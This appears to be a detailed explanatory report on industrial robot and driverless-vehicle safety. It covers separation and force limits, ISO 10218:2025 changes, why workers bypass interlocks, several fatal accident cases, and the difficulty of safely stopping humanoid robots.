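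The point on the robot from which the distance is measured also matters. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a minimum of about 800 mm for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s, and the robot has to stop when a person is within that distance of its base. If the arm is stretched towards the person at that moment, the gripper is much less than 800 mm away from them. The ISO definition avoids this by measuring from any moving part that could cause harm, including whatever the gripper is holding.

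A robot slows down for both people and delivery vehicles if its sensors cannot distinguish them. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* proposes distinguishing the two to recover the time lost slowing down for vehicles. This creates a new risk, because a robot that misclassifies a person as a vehicle could let that person come too close.

### When contact is allowed

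A company that uses power and force limiting accepts that the robot will sometimes touch people. OSHA distinguishes two kinds of robot that work this way. One is too weak or slow by design to do much harm. The other is stronger but has safety functions, such as torque sensors in every joint, that slow or stop it on contact. The limits are meant to prevent pain, and the ISO tables list them as force and pressure values for 29 regions of the body. OSHA states that contact with the face, temples and throat must be prevented, whatever the force.

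The integrator has to consider two types of contact. In *transient contact*, the arm bumps a shoulder and the shoulder moves away. In *quasi-static contact*, the arm presses a hand against a table and the hand cannot escape. A low speed makes a bump much less harmful, but the harm to a trapped hand depends mostly on how hard the motors keep pushing and how soon they stop.

For a bump, the force limit becomes a speed limit. The usual model treats the body region as a spring of stiffness *k* attached to a mass *mh*, and the robot as a moving mass *mr*. The energy of the collision is ½*μv*², where *μ* = *mr·mh*/(*mr* + *mh*). Compressing the spring until it pushes back with the maximum permitted force *F* takes an energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest safe speed:

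*v = F / √(μk)*

Suppose, for illustration, that the force limit for a person's trunk is 200 N, the stiffness is 25,000 N/m and the effective mass of the trunk is 40 kg. A bare arm with an effective moving mass of 5 kg may travel at up to 0.60 m/s. A gripper and part that together weigh 5 kg reduce the safe speed to 0.45 m/s. If nobody lowers the speed setting, the peak force in a collision is 268 N, a third over the limit. The safety function that monitors speed would report no fault, because the arm would be moving no faster than its settings allow.

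Added mass is only one way a tool or workpiece can make an arm dangerous even when the bare arm meets its limits. A force of 100 N spread over 10 square centimetres of padded cover produces a pressure of 10 N per square centimetre. At the edge of a metal sheet, with a contact area of 0.2 square centimetres, the same force produces 500 N per square centimetre. A force sensor in the arm would give the same reading in both cases, although the first contact leaves no mark and the second may cut. If the arm is holding a long panel, the far end also moves faster than the wrist. When the wrist turns at one radian per second (about 57 degrees per second), the rotation adds 0.5 m/s to the speed of a point half a metre away. The panel may also come close enough to the table to trap a hand, where the bare arm would have stayed well clear. A limit on contact force does not apply to a part that falls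 out of the gripper.

OSHA tells integrators to combine the manufacturer's figures for the arm with the mass of the tool and the part, identify where on the body contact could occur, and measure the force and pressure of each expected contact. The user should check periodically that the settings are still valid, for instance after a change of workpiece. Rounded edges, padding and springs between the arm and the tool all make the force and pressure limits easier to meet. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the integrator has to rely on experience to choose which points to measure, so a dangerous contact that nobody thought of goes unmeasured.

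Power and force limiting makes robots slow. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that companies typically set one constant speed, low enough for the worst collision possible at that workplace, and the robot keeps to it even when the room is empty. Many installations therefore combine force limiting with separation monitoring. The arm in the examples could travel at 1.0 m/s while the nearest person was at least 1.19 m away and slow down as they approached. Under separation monitoring alone, it would slow to 0.45 m/s when they were 0.75 m away and have to stop at 0.46 m. With a force limit that permits 0.45 m/s, it can keep working at that speed up to contact, as long as it cannot trap anyone or reach their head. But every part of the calculation then has to be correct, including the weight of whatever the gripper is holding.

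### What changed in ISO 10218:2025

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 listed the four techniques but gave few details on how to use them. The formula for separation and the tables of force limits were in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016 as a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard. The 2025 edition brings most of that content into Part 2. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the separation formula is now in a binding annex. The table of body limits and the method for measuring contact are in annexes that are only informative, although the main text refers to the limits and requires integrators to measure forces and pressures. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, an account by someone who took part in the drafting, says that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a separate standard.

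The wording changed from "collaborative robot" to "collaborative application" because, as the arithmetic above shows, the same arm can be acceptable with a foam gripper and dangerous with a sheet of steel. Part 2 now covers the whole robotic application, including the workpiece and the task program, whereas the 2011 edition focused on the robot, its tool and the equipment around it.

Part 1 now also covers misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, such as reaching past a guard to free a jammed part even though the manual forbids it. Since so many people are hurt while clearing jams and checking faults, this may prove one of the more useful changes, provided that designers respond by altering the machine and not just by adding another warning. Part 2 covers the same behaviour at stations where people load parts by hand, and includes advice on preventing bypasses in an annex. The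 integrator must also consider 22 kinds of task in the risk assessment, up from ten, ranging from commissioning to disposal.

Industrial robots now fall into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving arm of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 250 mm per second. All others are Class II, which IBF Solutions expects to include the vast majority. Performance levels rate the reliability of a safety function from a to e, with e the most reliable. Class I safety functions generally need only level b, while Class II requires level d, the general requirement for all robots in 2011. The lower requirement should make small robots cheaper. But the manufacturer determines the class by testing the robot without a tool, and 50 N, about the weight of a 5 kg bag, is more than enough to push a blade into a hand.

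The 2025 edition is also much more explicit about which safety functions a robot must have. According to Machine Design, it lists more than 20, compared with just a few in 2011. The new ones include a function that prevents an unexpected restart, and both parts now require an assessment of cyber threats. Hartmann and colleagues expect the extra measurement and paperwork to raise engineering costs even for simple installations, and think this could slow the use of robots beside people in jobs that do not really need it. At higher speeds, they think separation monitoring or an ordinary fence is often more practical than limiting force.

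The US version of the new edition is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. A3 (2025), the automation industry's trade association, published it in September 2025 to replace the 2012 version, and ANSI states that it contains both parts of ISO 10218 in full. A3 later published a third part, which has no counterpart in the ISO standard and sets requirements for companies that use robot cells. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* reports that all three parts are now published in one volume because they are meant to work together. OSHA's manual for inspectors still refers to the 2012 version, so an inspector and an integrator may be using different names for the same safeguard. Canada was also preparing to adopt the new edition of ISO 10218 when ISO released it, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025).

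The standard covers industrial robots in ordinary manufacturing. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the published scope of Part 1, excludes medical, military, underwater and space robots, service robots in places open to the public, consumer products, and machines that lift or carry people. Hartmann and colleagues also list excluded surroundings, including nuclear plants, explosive atmospheres, extreme climates and underground sites. It is less clear how the standard treats an arm mounted on a moving base, because the definition of an industrial robot now mentions mobile platforms, but the scope of Part 2 excludes the mobility of robots mounted on driverless trucks or platforms. Most plausibly, the standard applies to the arm's movements, and the company has to look elsewhere for rules on how the base drives among people.

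## Why are people found inside the boundary while the robot can still move?

People usually enter a robot cell because something has gone wrong or needs adjusting. They often leave the robot able to move because the fault appears only under power, or because a full shutdown would take much longer than the job. Engineers lay out a fenced cell mainly for production, when nobody needs to open the gate. During repairs and setup, people do need to go inside, and their safety can depend on where a colleague thinks they are.

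### Faults that appear only when the robot runs

Suppose a palletising robot, an arm that stacks boxes on pallets, drops one box in two hundred. The cause might be a cracked suction cup that loses its grip when the arm swings fast, or a cable that loses contact when the wrist is at a certain angle. Under lockout, the vacuum pump and sensor lights are off and the arm does not move. A technician can swap parts by guesswork, but to find the faulty one she has to watch the arm drop a box, and from outside the fence she may not be able to see the cup or hear it leak. Manual mode at reduced speed does not help much, because a cracked cup may still hold at 250 mm per second.

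The US lockout rule has a procedure for work that alternates between repair and testing. Workers clear away their tools, get everyone out, remove the locks, switch the power on and run the test. They then cut the power and lock it out again before anyone goes back in. At six minutes a round, three tests would take 18 minutes, which few people would object to, but thirty would take three hours. A technician who stays inside while a colleague presses the start button might finish all thirty in half an hour.

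Very short jobs create a similar temptation. Wiping dust off a sensor takes 20 seconds. If stopping the robot, opening the gate, resetting the cell and bringing the arm back to its starting position takes four minutes, a sensor that needs wiping twelve times a shift costs 48 minutes of production. With the gate interlock bypassed, it costs four. (These figures are invented, but anyone who runs a line can make the same calculation with real ones.)

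Setting up a new line brings many people inside the boundary at once. They teach the robots positions and align sensors, and staff from several suppliers may be working next to the operator's own electricians. Some guards may not be finished. Engineers also run machines without parts to test the sequence of movements, so a robot can stand still for an hour and then move because someone at a distant panel has started a test.

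### Ways past a working safeguard

Many gate interlocks consist of a switch on the frame and a metal tongue on the gate. When the tongue is in the switch, the switch signals that the gate is closed. Someone can produce the same signal with the gate open by pushing in a spare tongue. Some machines also have an electronic bypass that a technician turns on with a key for jobs that require an open gate. The bypass becomes dangerous when the key is left in after the job or when copies of the key circulate in the plant.

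A gate interlock does not stop the robot if someone climbs over the fence. In July 1981, Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, went to check a robot at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. Opening the gate in the robot's fence would have cut its power. According to press reports of the time, he climbed over the fence instead and accidentally touched the switch that started the robot, and its arm pushed him against a machine that cut gears.

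A worker can also walk in through the gate and pull it shut behind him, perhaps to watch the robot run from close by. The signal correctly reads "closed", and someone outside can then reset and start the robot.

Other safeguards fail without anyone bypassing them, because the plant has changed around them. A company stacks pallets beside a cell, and they hide one corner from the person at the reset button. Or it installs an overhead robot that serves two machines, while the gate on each machine still stops only that machine. Engineers call the equipment that a stop or interlock acts on its *span of control*, and the robot is outside the span of both gates. A technician who opens one of them sees the machine in front of him stop and may assume that everything within reach has stopped, including the robot.

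### The death of Ronald Adams

Ronald Adams, a skilled tradesman, died after a machine crushed him at the Dundee Engine Plant in Michigan, owned by the carmaker Stellantis. It happened shortly before 1:30 a.m. on 7 April 2025, according to the sheriff's statement in ClickOnDetroit's *Fatal accident at Stellantis Dundee Engine Plant claims life of worker* (2025). The sheriff gave his age as 62, but later accounts put it at 63. MIOSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, said he was doing maintenance on a conveyor line when a motorised arm pinned him to the conveyor.

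Most of the public detail comes from court documents that the Detroit News obtained. Two Balkan articles, Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA* and ATV's *Robot ubio radnika u kompaniji*, retell its report. The plant was refitting to make a new four-cylinder engine. Adams was repairing a large washer for engine parts, and a robotic arm carried the parts to and from it. Two colleagues went on a break, leaving him alone. A few minutes later, one of them came back and found him between the arm and the conveyor. In a statement, a worker described him as hunched over, with his right hand on the conveyor and the arm pressing on his right shoulder. His colleagues called an ambulance and had a plant electrician come to raise the arm. He died in hospital. The medical examiner found crushing injuries and traumatic asphyxia, which means pressure on his body had stopped him breathing.

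His widow, Shamenia Stewart-Adams, sued, claiming that the plant had neither adequate guards nor safe procedures for the job. Much of her case concerns a safety mechanism on the washer, which the family says someone bypassed electronically with a special key. The bypass allegedly let Adams reach into the washer and work on it while the surrounding equipment, including the arm, was not in a safe mode. The bypass is still an allegation, although ClubAlfa's *Corporate safety mantras fail*, a blog post about deaths at Stellantis, presents it as fact. Adams's lawyer told the Detroit News that there is no evidence that Adams himself used the key.

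According to the court documents, a worker had reported two days before the accident that the same robotic system moved while in test mode, which may have been another warning. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone investigated the report, or whether the arm was in test mode when it hit Adams. If the system could move in ways the maintenance staff did not expect, a person beside it was in danger unless it was locked out, even if every other procedure was in place.

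Fives Cinetic, which the lawsuit names as the washer's supplier, responded that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe working procedures. Stellantis asked the court to dismiss the case, and the judge refused, which lets the claim proceed but does not settle who was at fault. A Stellantis spokesperson quoted by ClubAlfa said that safety is "at the forefront of every decision we make".

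The supplier's answer is about what workers were meant to be allowed to do, which did not include working within reach of a live arm. The family claims that in practice they were allowed to do so. Both could be right. To judge between them, an investigator would need to know what the bypassed mechanism controlled. If it stopped both the washer and the arm, the key removed the protection from the arm. If it stopped only the washer, the arm could have hit Adams even with the interlock working, and the design of the line matters more.

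Claims that bypassing was routine at Dundee come mainly from the World Socialist Web Site, published by a socialist political movement that is running its own inquiry into the death. The site's labour editor, Jerry White, presented initial findings at a public hearing in July 2025. White (2025) calls the machine that killed Adams an overhead gantry, a robot that travels along a beam. A worker identified only as Nick told the World Socialist Web Site (2025) that managers commonly handed out "cheater keys", which made a machine register its gate as closed. He also said he had seen text messages in which unit leaders told staff to start machines before anyone had signed off that the lockout had been properly removed. In an earlier World Socialist Web Site article (2025), workers said people unscrewed interlocks and left the two halves joined while the doors were open. They also described mandatory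 weekend overtime and pressure to catch up after delays.

Most of these workers are anonymous, and the site politically opposes both the company and the union. Their accounts are specific enough for an inspector to check, for example by examining the interlock screws and counting the keys, but the accounts do not show what happened to Adams. MIOSHA's findings could confirm or contradict them. In July 2026, a World Socialist Web Site headline, *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026), still described the agency as silent.

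### The restart at Ottogi SF

On 21 September 2026 a palletising robot crushed a contractor's employee in his forties at Ottogi SF, a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, and he died in hospital four days later. No bypass was alleged. The food company Ottogi said in its stock-exchange disclosure, reported in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), that two workers had entered the area to check a fault. One came out, believed the other had left too, and pressed the reset button. The robot restarted and caught the other man, who was still inside, between its arm and a pallet.

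Ottogi's explanation is different in another report, *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사* (이, 2026). The company said a problem had come up during a test and workers had stopped the equipment to deal with it. They were then moved out and the equipment restarted, but nobody noticed that the man was still inside, tidying products on the pallet. In this version, clearing the area was a deliberate step that failed, and the victim was handling products, not inspecting the robot.

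The police account is closer to the disclosure. The daily 서울신문 reports that investigators believe the two men went under the stopped robot to inspect it, and that the colleague, a man in his fifties, came out first and restarted it by mistake. The police put the accident at about 11:45, while the company says 11:59. The police also say the other man was trapped against the floor, not a pallet. They are investigating the colleague and the business owner.

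The accounts disagree about what the man was doing and how the robot restarted, but in all of them the robot moved while someone outside the cell was wrong about who was inside. A reset should only allow the robot to accept a separate start command, so either this robot started on reset alone or the disclosure leaves out a second action. If pressing reset was enough to start the robot, the colleague had no second step at which to notice his mistake.

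According to 최 (2026), in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, early findings from South Korea's labour ministry suggest that the button was touched without the lockout and warning tags that robot repairs and inspections require. The victim's normal job was driving a forklift, not maintaining robots. Investigators are still trying to find out how he came to be checking one and whether a supervisor was present.

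### How often people defeat safeguards

The best-known figures on bypassing come from a survey of protective devices on metalworking machines, published in 2006 by HVBG, the German association of industrial accident insurers that later became part of DGUV. The survey found that companies bypassed about 37% of the devices, permanently or from time to time, and it attributed about a quarter of accidents at machines to bypassing. The researchers traced much of the bypassing to safeguards that got in the way of the work.

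The survey is twenty years old and covers machine tools in general, so 37% is not an estimate for today's robot cells. Its questionnaires may also undercount bypassing, because people may hide a practice that could get them disciplined, and a safety specialist who rarely works nights may not know about it. They may also overcount it, because people who have seen a lot of bypassing may be more willing to respond. Even at half that share, bypassing would have been an ordinary part of factory work rather than the habit of a few reckless people.

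The researchers also developed a way to predict which safeguards people will defeat, and ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks, includes a similar method. The designer lists every task on the machine, such as setup, program testing, fault-finding and cleaning, then asks whether a worker can do each one in an available operating mode with the safeguard active, and what the worker would gain by bypassing it. Possible gains include speed, a better view, less walking, less physical effort and fewer interruptions.

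For the palletising robot, the method would flag two tasks. Finding the cracked suction cup is impossible with the gate open in automatic mode and may be impossible at reduced speed, so the technician has to bypass the interlock or give up. Wiping the sensor is possible without a bypass, but a bypass saves 44 minutes a shift. The designer can see both problems before the robot is built, when changing a drawing costs less than moving a sensor in a running plant.

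### Worker error or a badly designed task

Investigators often blame the person who was hurt, as in most of the Korean accident records. There is a serious argument for this view. Somebody chose to insert the spare key or climb the fence, often after being trained not to. Designers cannot anticipate every shortcut, and if nobody is ever held responsible for bypassing a safeguard, more people may do it.

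People may bypass a robot's safeguards because they are careless, or because companies set tasks that people cannot do, or cannot do in the time allowed, with the safeguards working. If carelessness is the main cause, bypasses should be scattered across machines, follow particular people from job to job, and become less common when those people are retrained. If task design is the main cause, bypasses should cluster on certain machines and tasks, whoever is on shift, and continue after retraining until someone changes the machine, for instance by moving a sensor that needs regular cleaning outside the fence.

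The German survey supports task design as the explanation, because bypassing was so common and the reasons people gave for it were practical. This evidence is not conclusive, since people explaining their own rule-breaking have a motive to blame the machine. A site operator could run a better test by recording the machine, task and shift for each bypass, changing one troublesome machine, and comparing it with a similar machine where staff were only retrained.

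Error and design are hard to separate in these cases. By the police account, the colleague at Ottogi SF made a mistake, but it was a predictable one, because a person leaving a cell after a joint job can easily assume that the other is right behind him. By not having a lock on the power supply, the company let the other man's life depend on that assumption. At Dundee, the evidence does not yet show who used the alleged key or why. If managers handed out such keys, as the anonymous workers claim, the bypass was company practice, and blaming an individual mechanic would be wrong. Urada's death fits the error explanation best, because opening the fence would have protected him, but a low fence around a robot that takes a long time to restart makes people more likely to climb over.

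For prevention, the design explanation is more useful, because a sensor that no longer gets dirty needs no one to remember anything.

### Personal locks and trapped keys

The most effective change is to give people fewer reasons to go in. Engineers can put adjustment points, filters and sensors outside the fence, add a window or a camera where technicians need to see a gripper, and fix the cause of recurring jams. Where people still have to enter, the robot should have a mode that lets them do the job without a bypass.

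When the work can be done with the power off, each person who enters should attach a personal lock to the energy supply. In a group, the workers put the key to the main lock in a box, and each of them fastens a padlock to the box. Nobody can restore the power until the last padlock is off. At Ottogi SF, the first man out would have been unable to start the robot because his colleague's lock would still have been in place. The system fails if the whole team shares one lock, or if a supervisor cuts off a forgotten padlock without finding its owner.

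Personal locks on the power supply cannot protect someone who needs the robot switched on, but a *trapped-key system* can help. A worker first turns a key in the control panel, which disables automatic operation and allows him to remove the key and unlock the gate with it. Opening the gate releases further keys, and everyone who goes in takes one. The first key stays trapped in the gate lock until all the others are returned and the gate is locked again, so nobody can use it to restart automatic operation before then. One of the keys carried inside can also unlock manual mode, so that the person in the cell controls the robot, rather than a colleague outside.

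A trapped-key system would keep the robot from restarting if someone pulled the gate shut from inside, provided he had taken a key with him. It fails if the plant keeps duplicate keys in a drawer, or if anyone enters without a key. A cheaper measure is to put a padlock through the gate's bolt, so that the gate can't close while the padlock's owner is inside, and to fit a release handle for anyone who gets locked in.

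Placing the reset button where the person pressing it can see the whole cell, or adding a second button inside the fence, helps prevent a mistaken restart. Someone needs to check the view again after any new machine, shelf or stack of pallets arrives.

### Harder bypasses and recorded ones

Manufacturers can make interlocks harder to bypass. ISO 14119 grades them by how many codes their tongues or electronic tags can have. A switch with low coding has fewer than ten possible codes, so a spare tongue or tag from another machine may well work, whereas one with high coding has more than a thousand. Designers can also mount switches out of reach and use screws that cannot be undone with ordinary tools. These measures stop casual bypassing but do not remove the reason for it. A crew that still loses 48 minutes a shift may unbolt a fence panel instead, and removing a panel triggers no signal.

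The controller can also compare signals that should agree. Suppose its log shows forty jams in a week that workers can clear only from inside, but the gate signal never changed from "closed". Either people are climbing the fence or the signal is false. A supervisor can spot this discrepancy in existing data without having to see anyone enter.

Some work will still require switching a safeguard off temporarily. An operator can allow this openly, with a written reason, approval from a second person and substitute protection such as low speed with an enabling device. The controller records who switched the safeguard off and for how long. When the time runs out, the robot stops and stays stopped until someone restores the safeguard. It should not return to automatic operation by itself, because the person who asked for the bypass may still be inside.

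The log also helps identify design faults. If technicians request the same bypass thirty times a month, the machine lacks a mode or an access point that the job needs. The log helps only if people can ask without fear of punishment, since technicians who are reprimanded for asking will go back to using the spare key. Reports of unexpected movement need an even firmer response. After a worker reported that the system at Dundee had moved in test mode, the safest course would have been to keep everyone out of its reach, or lock it out, until someone had explained the movement.

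## How are driverless vehicles and humanoid robots bounded inside a plant?

A driverless vehicle uses the same aisles as people, so its safeguarded space has to move with it. Laser scanners monitor the floor around the vehicle, and it brakes when something enters the area it needs for stopping. Mapped routes and fleet software keep vehicles out of each other's way but usually do little to protect people. Humanoid robots are harder to stop safely because most fall over when they lose power.

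### Routes, zones and right of way

Older driverless vehicles follow a wire or a magnetic strip in the floor. Newer ones store a map and calculate their position on it by using a laser to measure the distance to reflectors, walls or racks. They follow routes that an engineer has drawn on the map, or plan their own within a permitted area. Fleet software assigns jobs to each vehicle and divides the routes into sections, so that when one vehicle reserves a crossing, the next waits until the first has left it.

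Engineers do not normally count any of this as a safety function. The fleet software runs on ordinary computers, communicates over the plant's wireless network, and tracks vehicles but not pedestrians. If it mistakenly lets two vehicles into the same crossing, their scanners should still stop them.

A no-go area on the map has the same weakness. Suppose a supervisor blocks an aisle in the fleet software while electricians work there on a scaffold. If someone has moved the racks that a vehicle navigates by, the vehicle may miscalculate its position by two metres and turn into the aisle anyway. Its scanner may detect the legs of the scaffold but miss a platform that sticks out at chest height, so the electricians also need a physical barrier. Pausing a vehicle from the control room is not a substitute for lockout either, because someone may send it a new job while a technician is reaching under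 it.

A restricted zone protects people when a fence surrounds it and opening the gate stops the vehicles inside. The vehicles need their own way in, often through a light curtain that the controls switch off briefly as each one passes. Someone walking close behind a vehicle could get through while the curtain is off.

### Scanner fields that change with speed and load

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane, usually less than 20 cm above the floor, and measures how long the light takes to return. An engineer defines a protective field within that plane, and anything that enters it triggers a protective stop. Many vehicles also slow down or sound a horn when something enters a larger warning field.

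The protective field must be at least as long as the vehicle's stopping distance, which is the speed multiplied by the reaction time, plus the speed squared divided by twice the braking deceleration. In this invented example, the vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s² when empty and 0.9 m/s² with a heavy pallet. The engineer adds 0.25 m for measurement errors.

| | Loaded, 0.3 m/s | Empty, 1.5 m/s | Loaded, 1.5 m/s |
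|---|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking | 0.09 m | 0.45 m | 0.45 m |
| Distance while braking | 0.05 m | 0.75 m | 1.25 m |
| Allowance | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| **Length of field** | **0.39 m** | **1.45 m** | **1.95 m** |

If the vehicle used one long field at every speed, it would stop for each rack it passed and could never approach a loading station, so the controller stores many fields and switches between them according to the measured speed, steering angle and load. If, for example, a faulty load sensor makes the controller use the "empty" field while the vehicle carries the heavy pallet, the vehicle will hit a person standing at the edge of the field at about 0.67 m/s.

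The usual calculation for vehicles also assumes that the person stands still, whereas the separation formula for robot arms accounts for the person's movement. The loaded vehicle takes almost two seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers more than 3 m in that time and may reach it while it is still moving.

A driverless forklift has to drive its forks into a pallet that its scanner would register as an obstacle, so the controls shrink or switch off the scanner's protective field at the fork end. A person between the forks and the pallet is then less protected than anywhere else in the building.

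### ISO 3691-4 and R15.08

ISO 3691-4, first published in 2020, is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. It treats person detection, speed monitoring, braking and the emergency stop as safety functions, and generally requires performance level d for person detection. To test person detection, engineers put two cylinders in the vehicle's path. One stands upright, 70 mm across and 400 mm tall, about the size of a lower leg. The other lies on the floor, 200 mm across and 600 mm long, and represents a fallen person. A vehicle can pass both tests and still fail to detect a head or an arm under its raised forks.

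The standard also covers the building. Where vehicles run among people, the company should leave at least 0.5 m clear on each side of the vehicle and its load, so that nobody gets pinned against a rack. Where there is less room, or where the vehicle has to reduce its detection field, the company must mark the area as hazardous and the vehicle must slow down. If neither is enough, the company can fence the area and fit interlocks to its gates.

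ANSI/A3 R15.08, an American standard, covers industrial mobile robots. Part 1 (2020) is for manufacturers and Part 2 (2023) is for integrators. Type A is a mobile platform on its own, Type B adds equipment such as a conveyor, and Type C carries a robot arm. ISO 10218 excludes the mobility of a robot arm's moving base, and Type C partly fills that gap. The engineer of a Type C robot has to consider the movements of the arm and the platform together. An arm that reaches beyond the edge of its platform can hit someone outside the scanner field, and a sudden stop by the platform can swing the arm forward.

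### The death at the bottling plant

On 9 December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator in the warehouse of a water-bottling company in Washington State. He had worked there for about a year. The main public account is the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018). The forklifts, called laser-guided vehicles, moved pallets of water and navigated by lasers and reflectors. When a vehicle's sensors detected an obstacle, it stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle.

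The manufacturer's manual required workers to trigger an emergency stop first, which would keep the vehicle still until somebody reset it by hand. State rules also prohibit employers from allowing anyone under the raised part of a forklift, loaded or empty. Signs on the vehicle warned workers not to stand there.

Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks. The sensors registered any strip hanging in the detection field as an obstacle, and other employees said these "stringers" frequently set off the alarms. That day an alarm sounded while the man was working in the warehouse. Investigators believe he tried to pull a strip from under the raised forks without triggering an emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling outside the sensor field. When the plastic came away, the vehicle resumed its task, and the forks came down and crushed him against the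 wheel cover.

A colleague heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw the man slumped over the vehicle. The sensors did not keep the vehicle still while he was lying on it, and it started moving again. The colleague ran over and triggered the emergency stop. The man had severe injuries to his chest and jaw, and died in hospital.

As the department describes it, the condition for movement came down to this:

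*vehicle may continue = automatic mode AND detection field clear AND no emergency stop active*

By removing the plastic, the man met the second condition and started the vehicle. The sensors could detect the plastic but not the person removing it, and the alarm drew people close to a vehicle that would move as soon as they cleared the plastic. In a similar OSHA case, a worker restarted a robot by cleaning a reflector.

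The department warns that its narrative uses preliminary data and is not a final finding on the cause. The narrative does not establish whether his colleagues usually triggered the emergency stop before removing plastic. People had a reason to skip that step, because alarms were frequent and each stop required an extra reset.

eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, a version of the narrative in an online safety library, includes advice to put the manufacturer's safety requirements into the company's written procedures. This suggests, without proving it, that the plant's own procedures may have omitted the emergency stop. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, repeat that advice and also recommend training, refresher courses and spot checks.

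These are all procedural measures, which rank last among safeguards. Better pallet wrap would have removed most of the reason to reach under the forks, and a sensor covering the space below them might have detected him. The manufacturer could also have required a manual reset after every obstacle stop, but then a vehicle that stopped for a passing pedestrian would wait until someone came to release it. Instead, a vehicle could restart by itself after a brief obstruction, such as a pedestrian who clears the path within seconds, and need a manual reset after a long one, such as a strip of plastic, or whenever its forks are raised.

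### Why switching off a humanoid can make it more dangerous

When a driverless forklift loses power, its brakes engage and it stays where it is. A two-legged humanoid needs powered motors to keep its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person who pressed the stop button.

A rigid pole gives a rough idea of such a fall. If a uniform pole of height *L* topples from upright, its top hits the floor at √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 1.7 m pole, that is 7.1 m/s, nearly thirty times the 250 mm per second allowed for a robot arm in manual mode. From a two-degree lean, the fall takes about a second and a half. A real humanoid would probably buckle at the knees and hit the floor more slowly, but the direction of its fall would be harder to predict.

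One answer is a controlled stop. The robot keeps its power, puts down whatever it is carrying, and sits or kneels before the controls switch off its motors. This works as long as the balance control works. If the robot is falling because a knee motor has failed or its software has crashed, it may be unable to sit or kneel. A controlled stop also takes time, but someone whose hand is caught in the robot's elbow needs the force to stop at once. The robot may therefore need to cut power to its arms immediately while keeping its legs powered.

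Monitored standstill, in which an arm stays powered but must not move, is also difficult for a balancing robot, which constantly makes small corrections and may have to take a step if someone bumps into it. A safety function that treated every step as a fault and cut the power would make the robot fall, which the function is meant to prevent.

The company can instead keep people far enough away that a falling robot cannot hit them. The arm in the earlier example needed 1.19 m of separation. For a humanoid with the same speed and stopping time, an engineer would have to add roughly the robot's height, which brings the distance to about 2.9 m, or more if the robot carries a long part. That takes up a lot of floor in a crowded plant. A fenced work cell needs less room if the fence can withstand a falling robot, but it brings back the problems of gates, resets and people left inside, and someone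 still has to go in to pick up a fallen robot.

Some manufacturers put a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base wide enough to keep the robot upright without power. Such a robot can stop much like any other vehicle, but it cannot climb stairs and may tip over if it brakes hard with its arms stretched out.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

No finished international standard covers balancing robots in factories. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, a standard for service robots, does not address industrial sites. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, slides from the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argues more broadly that existing standards were written for static, isolated machines. That description does not fit ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, but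 the existing standards do leave out robots that have to balance.

ISO 25785-1 is intended to fill the gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. The draft can still change substantially, and national standards bodies have yet to vote on a later version. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. A parallel project to adopt the standard in Europe began in January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a page from DIN, the German standards institute.

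The standard leaves out several uses that a buyer might expect it to cover. It applies only to workplaces where the public has no access or restricted access, so it could cover a robot in a warehouse but not the same robot in a shop. It excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by a person, though a humanoid that can also walk by itself would seem to remain covered even if staff steer it remotely for most of the day. It also excludes freezers, underground sites and loads such as molten metal.

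Part 1 covers the robot, and ISO plans a Part 2 on integrating the robot into a workplace. Until both exist, a company can borrow methods from the standards for arms and vehicles, but it has to decide for itself how far people should stand from a robot that may fall.

### Humanoids at work

The simplest arrangement has been to give the humanoid its own area. From 2024, Agility Robotics ran its two-legged robot Digit in a work cell closed to people at a GXO warehouse near Atlanta. Keeping people out avoids most of the problem with falls, but it also gives up much of a humanoid's supposed advantage, the ability to work in spaces built for people.

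The best-documented factory deployment is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the Californian company Figure AI supplied its Figure 02 robot to load parts. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that over 11 months the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and walked an estimated 200 miles or more. BMW Group's release on the earlier trial quotes Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, as saying the robot can do a wide range of complex tasks "fully autonomously".

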